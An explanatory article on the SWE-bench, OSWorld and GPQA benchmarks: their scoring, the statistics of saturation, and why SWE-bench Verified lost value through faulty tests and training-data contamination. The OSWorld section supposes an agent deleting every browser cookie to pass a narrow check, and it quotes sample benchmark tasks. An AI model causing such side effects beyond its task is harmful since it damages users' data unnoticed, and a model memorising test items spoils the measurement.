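# Saturated AI Benchmarks and Human Baselines in Coding, Computer Use and Science

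## What do SWE-bench, OSWorld and GPQA test, and how are they scored?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers use it to compare models. A grader, which can be a program or a person, decides whether each answer counts as correct. Results are usually reported as a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the grader accepted the model's answer, so a model that solves 45 of 2,294 tasks has a pass rate of 1.96 percent. SWE-bench, OSWorld and GPQA are three widely used benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In SWE-bench, models fix faults and add requested features in real software. In OSWorld, they do chores on a desktop computer. In GPQA, they answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers published the three benchmarks in 2023 and 2024,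 when the best models failed most of the tasks. By late 2026, the best systems passed at least 90 percent of the tasks on the versions then in use.

The scores matter outside research, and developers quote them when they launch a model. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, became a standard figure in these announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent for that model on a newer test, OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7 percent for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. People choosing a model for their work can compare scores with prices. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a web-programming framework, published such a comparison of 17 models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, at total costs of $75 and $120 respectively.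 Scores also help developers decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists SWE-bench among the evaluations in the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. Underestimating a model's abilities is as damaging for this purpose as overestimating them, because it makes a capable model look harmless.

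### SWE-bench

Open-source software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, keep public lists of "issues", which are bug reports and feature requests. Programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", which are sets of proposed changes that often include tests, short programs that check whether the software works correctly. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), based mainly at Princeton University, built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these issues and pull requests. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been accepted by the maintainers, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and dropped cases where no test went from failing to passing or where the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

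The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. It is not given the tests or the reference solution, which is the human-written fix the task is based on (also called the gold patch). A grading program restores the old code, installs the project, inserts the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the patch resolves the issue. The regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit.

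One SWE-bench task comes from Astropy, a code library for astronomers. A user reports that Astropy crashes on QDP data files when their commands are in lower case, although the QDP program itself ignores case. The prompt contains this report, source files from the library, a sample patch to show the format, and an instruction to reply with a single patch. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, changed the search pattern for commands from upper case to lower case, so upper-case commands no longer matched. The human fix made the search ignore case. The grader had one fail-to-pass test and eight regression tests for this task. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke existing behaviour, so it received no credit.

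SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests, so the patch need not resemble the human one. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude 2 wrote its own conversion routine where the human programmer had used an existing option. Jimenez and colleagues thought Claude 2's code was clumsy, but it passed all the tests and counted as solved.

When SWE-bench was released, Claude 2 had the best score, 1.96 percent. The test setup was more limited than those used today. A simple search program picked the source files for the prompt, and the model had one attempt and could not run code. When given exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it scored 4.8 percent. It also had trouble with the patch format, and only 43 percent of its patches could be applied to the code.

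### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests computer use rather than coding. It has 369 tasks in Ubuntu, a free operating system, and in common programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. About a quarter of the tasks (101) require several programs. Many tasks came from forums, tutorials and video guides, so the instructions are often as vague as real requests.

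Each OSWorld task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which testers can reset to a saved state so that mistakes do no lasting damage. A set-up file first puts documents in place and opens windows, so that the task starts partway through a piece of work. The model then receives an instruction, such as a request for help removing the tracking data that Amazon might have saved. It also receives a screenshot, a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen (the "accessibility tree"), or both. It replies with a line of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. The virtual machine carries out the action, and the model receives the new state of the screen. This cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

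The grader runs only after that. For the Amazon task, a script fetches the browser's cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor, and checks whether Amazon's are gone. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 such functions for the benchmark. Most tasks yield one point or none, though the scoring rule allows partial credit. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because the user asks for a feature that does not exist, and the model earns the point for these by declaring failure.

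Checking the final state gives credit for any route to the goal, but it does not detect what else the agent did along the way. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass a check that Amazon's cookies were gone. The researchers acknowledged that they had found no efficient way to detect side effects.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score at release, 12.24 percent, using the text listing. With only screenshots, which is how a person sees a computer, no model scored above 5.8 percent.

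### GPQA

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. Specialists who held or were pursuing a doctorate wrote its four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which a layperson should not be able to answer with a search engine. To check this, the researchers gave the questions to skilled people from outside the field, who had web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-specialists got 34 percent right. Random guessing would get 25 percent.

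GPQA's questions come in three nested sets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists them as Extended (546 questions), Main (448) and Diamond (198). Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. A "GPQA score" now nearly always means a score on Diamond.

One GPQA physics question concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must choose which of four energy differences would allow the states to be clearly distinguished: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. Under the uncertainty principle, a state with lifetime τ has an energy uncertainty of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The shorter-lived state therefore has an uncertainty of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and the answer is 10⁻⁴, the only option larger than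 that. In one common set-up, the prompt tells the model to reply with only the letter of its choice, and the grader compares that letter with the answer key, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as a correctly reasoned answer.

GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA when the benchmark was released, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Part of that score could come from guessing, since each question has four answer options. A model that knew the answer to 19 percent of the questions and picked at random on the rest would also score about 39 percent.

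### From a score to a conclusion

A published pass rate reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a test. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, with an early harness that only retrieved files, and 28.3 percent with a later one. The effect has since shrunk. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models, lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6, 76.4 and 76.2 percent under three harnesses. The highest score came from a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that scores rose significantly after the harness, test environments and length limits changed in February 2026.

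The ceiling is the highest score a model could earn honestly, and it is below 100 percent when some tasks or answers are faulty. One task in the original SWE-bench is to fix a bug that makes scikit-learn ignore a setting named "copy". The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words that the programmers chose in a discussion the model cannot see. A sensible fix fails that test. This is called a false fail, because the grader rejects a correct answer. If five tasks in a hundred had such a defect, the ceiling would be 95 percent. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks for such defects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed the review, although some faults remain.

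Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, which helps them even if they don't memorise the answers. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues and fixes were public on GitHub long before they became test material. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing results on older and newer issues. Claude 2 solved 4.87 percent of issues from before 2023 and 4.23 percent of later ones, a small gap that they found reassuring. But with so few tasks solved, a modest advantage from contamination would have been hard to detect.

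A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on a benchmark under particular conditions. OSWorld's is 72.36 percent, from computer science students who had not used the programs before. For GPQA the usual figure is 65 percent, from specialists in each question's field. SWE-bench has no human baseline. Its creators tested no people, and the reference solutions show only that somebody once solved each task. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 77.8 percent of the repairs would take an experienced engineer under an hour. That estimate assumes the engineer finds the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than all of the tasks.

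Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A high pass rate on SWE-bench is good evidence that a model can write patches that pass the tests of 12 Python projects, but weaker evidence that its code is fit for use. Jimenez and colleagues warned that code from models was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code, even when it ran correctly.

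### Top scores in late 2026

The release scores are now history, as the newest published results show.

| Test at release | Best score then | Version now in use | Newest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks (2023) | 1.96% (Claude 2) | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OSWorld, 369 tasks (2024) | 12.24% (GPT-4) | OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) |
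| GPQA, 448 questions (2023) | 39% (GPT-4) | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The SWE-bench figure comes from Vals AI, a testing company, and dates from 1 September 2026. The OSWorld figure, from 7 August 2026, comes from *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table published by the software company Yutori. A complete agent system achieved that score. Among models that work without extra aids, Claude Fable 5 leads with 86.0 percent. The GPQA figure comes from *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, another testing company. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, leads with 95.45 percent, or 189 of the 198 questions.

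The two score columns are not quite comparable because both the tasks and the harnesses have changed. Claude 2 wrote one patch from files that a search program had chosen. Claude Opus 5 searched the code and ran commands for nearly ten minutes per task, which cost $1.29. Removing faulty tasks also raised scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 16 percent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A doubling like that accounts for only a small part of the rise from 2 percent to 97 percent.

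The top three models on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved 485, 482 and 481 of the 500 tasks, and the company has stopped running the test on new models.

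## When is a benchmark saturated, and how can one tell?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably show which of them is better. The score at which this happens depends on the number of tasks, how hard they are for the models being compared, and how far apart the models are. Claude Opus 5 leads the third-placed model on SWE-bench Verified by four tasks in 500, which could reflect a small real advantage or luck.

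### Why tasks that half the models solve are the most useful

A task helps to compare two models only if one solves it and the other does not. Suppose twelve models take a test. A task that six of them solve separates 6 × 6 = 36 of the 66 pairs. A task that eleven solve separates only 11 pairs, and a task that all twelve solve separates none. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test, with 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All twelve models solved 143 questions and none solved another five, so 36.5 percent of the test contributed nothing to the ranking. Another 134 questions, a third of the test, supplied 69 percent of its power to separate pairs of models.

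Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams, makes the same point with probabilities. Its common two-parameter version gives each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the task divides weaker models from stronger ones. It gives each model an ability θ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

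*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the information that a task provides about a model's ability as a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model passes the task and a is how sharply the task distinguishes between models of different ability. When the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, P is 0.5 and P(1 − P) is 0.25. When P is 0.95, P(1 − P) is only 0.0475. If the tasks were otherwise alike, a test on which a model passes 95 percent of tasks would therefore need about five times as many tasks to measure its ability as precisely as a test on which it passes 50 percent.

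A test item best detects a small gain in ability when the chance of success, P, is one half, even though a single result is also most random there. Near the ceiling the randomness shrinks, but the effect of a real improvement shrinks faster. A small gain in ability, Δθ, raises P by about aP(1 − P)Δθ, while the standard deviation of a single result is √(P(1 − P)). The ratio of the two is a√(P(1 − P))Δθ, which is largest when P is one half. When P is 95 percent, the standard deviation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.22, but the same gain in ability raises the score only about a fifth as much.

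As models improve, easy tasks are the first to stop distinguishing between them. In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, presented in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a task contributes most to a benchmark's discriminative power when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current systems. Its contribution falls as they overtake it, and falls further if the task leaks. Hard tasks provide the remaining discriminative power until models solve those too. Tasks far beyond every model's ability don't distinguish between models either, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes of a collection of 5,255 tasks from eight benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the leading model in Vals AI's results missed only nine of the 198 questions, so a better model can show its superiority only on those nine.

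### The sampling error of a score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger pool of questions its creators could have asked. A model's score then differs by chance from its pass rate on the whole pool, which is the figure of interest.

The size of this chance error follows from a short calculation. Each question yields 1 or 0. If the true pass rate is p, the average squared distance of a result from p, its variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers to n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The pass rate is this number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

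SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In practice, the observed score is used for p. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list on 1 September 2026 with 95.45 percent. The standard error of that score is √(0.9545 × 0.0455 / 198) = 0.0148, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 92.6 to 98.4 percent. The formula is only approximate for scores this close to 100 percent.

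For the difference between two models, the variances add again if the errors are independent:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 95.20 percent and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70 percent. Grok's standard error is 1.6 points, so the standard error of the difference between first and third place is 2.2 points. The difference itself is 0.75 points, or one and a half questions. (The half question presumably comes from averaging Vals AI's two prompts, one with worked examples and one without.) By this formula, the test would need more than 6,000 questions for a lead of this size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

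Both models answered the same questions, however, so Miller recommends a paired comparison, in which questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If r is the correlation between the two sets of results, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2r × SE₁ × SE₂. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between first and third place drops from 2.2 to 1.5 points, which is still twice the lead.

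Pairing also shows how little room is left at the top of GPQA Diamond. Suppose a new model correctly answers every question the leader got right, plus some of the nine it missed. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. Five disagreements would all favor the same model one time in 16, and six would do so one time in 32. The new model would therefore have to solve at least six of the nine for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the answer key were wrong on four of the nine, a model could match it on at most five by answering correctly, which would be too few.

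The simple formulas leave out some sources of error. One is that models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is usually larger than the error from the choice of questions. Testers can average it out by repeating the test. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, the smallest real difference that testers have an 80 percent chance of detecting is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Repetition cannot remove the error from the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions even when the models' answers do not vary.

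Related questions add less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that correcting for this grouping tripled its standard error. SWE-bench could have a similar problem, since more than a third of its original tasks come from one project, Django. Standard errors from typical testing set-ups are also 40 to 60 percent too small, according to work by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

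### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers have used "saturation" to mean several different things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a threshold of 90 percent in one place, and in another calls a benchmark saturated when the standard deviation of contemporary models' scores approaches zero. Neither criterion accounts for the number of questions. A one-point gap between two models scoring near 95 percent could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 questions, but almost certainly not on a test of 50,000.

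In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnant. A breakthrough in model design can end stagnation, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example in their conference slides. A saturated benchmark can't recover this way, because even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

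Stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation because nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling is. The top five models on LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, scored within 1.1 points of each other at about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues interpreted this as stagnation, but a low plateau can also be permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that some tasks have a ceiling well below 100 percent because the prompt lacks information that the right answer depends on, such as a reader's taste in prose. In Majumdar's comparison, the top scores on most writing tests were close together but well below the maximum, while the mathematics tests whose top scores were close together were all nearly solved. This pattern fits the theory, although a weakness common to all current models would also produce it.

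Saturation can also apply to single tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a task as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all solved it. Its experiments used only transcripts of correct solutions to such tasks, so pass rates could not distinguish the models. An AI judge compared the transcripts in pairs to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. Its prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The method was less dependable over time, and in mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Still, the result suggests that tasks can provide useful information about a model even when their pass rates no longer do.

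### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score, s₁, and the k-th best, s_k, with k normally set to 5, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s_k) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s_k(1 − s_k)] / n^α)

S = e^(−R²)

The saturation index, S, equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Saturation counts as very high when S is 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

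The exponent α sets the effective test size. With α = 1, the denominator is the ordinary standard error of a difference. The default, α = 0.5, replaces n with its square root, so the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond count as about 14. Akhtar and colleagues chose this default to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size.

For the three GPQA Diamond scores of September 2026, k is 3 and the gap is 0.0075. With α = 0.5, the standard error is √((0.0434 + 0.0502) / 14.07) = 0.0816, R is 0.092, R² is 0.0085 and S is 0.99. With α = 1, the standard error is 0.0217, R is 0.345, R² is 0.119 and S is 0.89. Both values of S indicate strong saturation. But the default k of 5 brings in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 93.94 percent, and S then falls to 0.97 with α = 0.5 and to 0.64, which is only moderate, with α = 1.

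Other benchmarks are just as sensitive to α. Akhtar and colleagues published worked figures for five of them: LiveBench, Math-500 (mathematics problems), LiveCodeBench (programming), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). The last column below shows the index recalculated from those figures with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
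|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2026 | 198 | 1.5 | 0.97 (very high) | 0.64 (moderate) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.01 (very low) |

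Every benchmark in the table changes category, although their order stays the same. The index is therefore better suited to comparing benchmarks, or to following one over time, than to declaring a benchmark saturated. GPQA Diamond is an example of the second use. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, its top five models scored between 82.9 and 87.7 percent, which gives an index of 0.88 with α = 0.5 and 0.16 with α = 1. By September 2026, the two values had risen to 0.97 and 0.64. (Their table lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond instead of 198. That error would lower the first value to 0.80, which is still in the high band.)

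A more basic limitation is that the index covers only the first half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. This is why LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its best model loses about a fifth of the marks. A high index means that the leading models have similar scores. Judging whether they could still score higher requires looking at the scores themselves and the quality of the tasks.

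### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to find out which kinds of benchmark saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and sufficient results, then added some to fill gaps. The final 60 were all text-based and included GPQA and SWE-bench. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, language, answer format and other properties.

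Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. In a regression that combined the properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Tests with free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice tests. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Test sets with private questions or answers showed no advantage. Tests made by experts held up better than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

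The count of 29 depends on the settings of the index. Of the five benchmarks with published worked figures, three have high or very high saturation with α = 0.5, but only one does with α = 1. The count also includes stagnant benchmarks, since the index cannot distinguish them from saturated ones.

The effect of test size comes partly from the formula for the index, which includes the number of questions. If two tests have the same scores, the larger one always gets the lower value, so the regression was almost certain to find an effect. Using more questions is still good advice, because it allows finer distinctions, provided that the questions are hard enough for the best models to miss some.

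Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, and Ulurmak and Kurban call it suggestive in their review. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests, but they acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish this. General progress could also explain the trend, because models have had more time to improve since the older tests were released.

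The result on private tests is the least certain. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, according to the paper's fuller analysis (another passage gives eight). If privacy made no difference, all four would be unsaturated by chance about 6 percent of the time. Even that outcome would have narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, so the study had almost no chance of detecting a benefit. Privacy protects a test from contamination, but the test will still saturate when models learn to do its tasks without having seen them.

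### Human level, and when saturation is good news

A benchmark can still distinguish between models after they pass the human baseline, so passing it is not sufficient for saturation. News reports often treat that moment as the end of a benchmark, but Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation. In Vals AI's results on GPQA, OpenAI's o1 scored 73.23 percent and its later model o3 scored 84.09 percent. Both scores are above the specialists' 65 percent, and the gap between them is 2.7 standard errors, large enough to distinguish the two models. GPQA continued to distinguish between models well above the human baseline until the leaders' scores clustered in the nineties.

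Models don't have to reach human level for a benchmark to saturate. SWE-bench Verified has no human baseline, yet its top scores bunched near the maximum. A benchmark could even saturate with models still below the human score, for example if the people who set the baseline had background knowledge that the prompt doesn't give the models.

A benchmark that the leading models have saturated can still be useful for other purposes. Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list has 138 entries, with scores from 27 to 95 percent, so the test still separates weak models from strong ones. The developer of a small, cheap model can learn a good deal from such a benchmark, even if it is no longer informative about the most expensive models.

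Saturation is good news when a test is valid and the skill it measures is clearly defined, because it means the best models have mastered that skill. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and describe saturation as neutral in itself. How much mastery a score can establish depends on the size of the test. A model that correctly answered all 198 questions on a flawless test could still have a true failure rate of up to 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate may be acceptable for a study aid but far too high for a system that acts thousands of times a day without supervision.

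Converging scores are a problem when the test is too small or too narrow to detect the remaining differences between models. Two models with equal scores may then differ in how they handle unfamiliar problems. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on benchmarks with known validity problems, where it creates false confidence that a question about a model's capabilities is settled. They see a particular risk in regulations that name fixed lists of benchmarks, since authorities often cannot update the lists as quickly as the tests become outdated.

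## Why did SWE-bench Verified stop measuring coding progress?

OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI said that many of the tasks the best models still failed had faulty tests, so better code could raise scores only slightly. It also said that the models had been trained on some of the tasks and their fixes, so higher scores could come from memorization. The evidence for both claims is good, but it is much less clear how much memorization raises scores.

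### From the first review to the second

In the 2024 review, three developers independently rated each of the 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of them gave it a severe rating. It reported that reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1 percent for their tests. The review removed 68.3 percent of the tasks altogether, leaving about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. The final 500 were still mostly quick repairs. A developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

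Even then, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, but between August 2025 and February 2026 the best result went only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). OpenAI described these 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

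All 82 faulty tasks had passed the first review. The 2024 reviewers did not necessarily know the projects and had to spot faults by reading. The 2026 engineers started from a list of tasks that a strong model kept failing, which probably made the faults easier to find. The 59.4 percent fault rate therefore applies only to those 138 tasks and is little guide to the other 362, which o3 solved reliably.

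### Narrow and wide tests

The most common fault, in 49 of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution, which OpenAI calls a narrow test. One example is pylint-4551, a task from the Python code checker Pylint. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and in the issue a user asks for these diagrams to show the data types that programmers have noted in their code. The programmer who made the original fix wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports the function by name. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, the import fails, none of the tests in the file run, and the grader rejects the patch.

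Another 26 tasks had wide tests, which check for things that the task description leaves out. For example, sympy-18199 involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that should find numbers x whose n-th power leaves the same remainder as a number a when divided by p. The task description covers only one bug, where the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The human programmer fixed this bug and two other reported problems in a single pull request, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

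The remaining seven flawed tasks had other problems. Nearly all the faults therefore produce false fails, penalising a model for lacking information that the task doesn't provide.

### A ceiling near 84 percent

If a model without inside knowledge fails all 82 flawed tasks, it can score at most 83.6 percent on the benchmark (418 of 500 tasks).

The best score in February 2026, 80.9 percent, was 2.7 points below that ceiling, a gap of 13 or 14 tasks. The standard error on 500 tasks is 1.8 points at that score, so the leading model's score would have been hard to distinguish from a flawless programmer's. Most of the useful range had disappeared earlier. o3 reliably solved 362 tasks, or 72.4 percent of the benchmark, which left only 56 sound tasks between that level and the ceiling.

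The estimate assumes that the 362 unaudited tasks are sound and that nobody can pass a flawed task honestly. The first assumption is plausible because o3 passed those tasks repeatedly, although it may have relied on memory for some of them. The second is too strict. OpenAI concedes that some models might think of the name `get_annotation` unprompted. The name follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, a function already in that Pylint module. A thorough programmer might also notice and fix the other two faults in SymPy's function without being asked. If good guesses and thorough work were enough to pass a quarter of the flawed tasks, the ceiling would rise to 87.7 percent.

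### Scores above the line

Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 13.1 points above its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reported three more scores above 84 percent and still stated that engineers had verified the 500 tasks to be solvable. Claude Opus 5 then scored 97.0 percent in Vals AI's test.

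The last column of the table shows how many flawed tasks each model must have passed even if it solved all 418 sound ones. Some counts include half a task because Anthropic averages its scores over five runs.

| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 403 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
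| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

Claude Opus 4.8's score is close to what a capable model might reach by guessing well. Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks, which is harder to explain by guessing. Either the engineers judged many tasks too harshly, or the newest models are very good at anticipating unstated requirements, or they know details of the original fixes. All three could be true, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which are.

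A score below the line doesn't rule out contamination either. OpenAI first noticed contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled such a parameter from around Django 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model probably learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. A human programmer who had used Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage.

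### What the models remembered

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

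All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini's is the most telling of the examples OpenAI published. Given little more than the identifier django-11099, it described a fault in the rule for valid usernames and wrote out the corrected rule exactly. GPT-5.2 received a hint containing half of a solution, that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It supplied the other half, an identical check for a missing password.

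Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines of Astropy code word for word, including the comment above them. The human fix deleted these lines, so they are still in the code a model receives at the start of the task. This shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy's source code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had memorised the fix, especially since GPT-5 had already described the change in its question.

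This kind of probing proves exposure, because a model can hardly guess a long passage exactly, but it does not show how many points the exposure added. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks showed strong contamination. A model may also recall a fix under expert questioning but not use that memory during a test. Most importantly, memory raises a score only on tasks the model would otherwise fail. The username fix replaces one symbol in each of two lines, and a good model could have found it without seeing it before.

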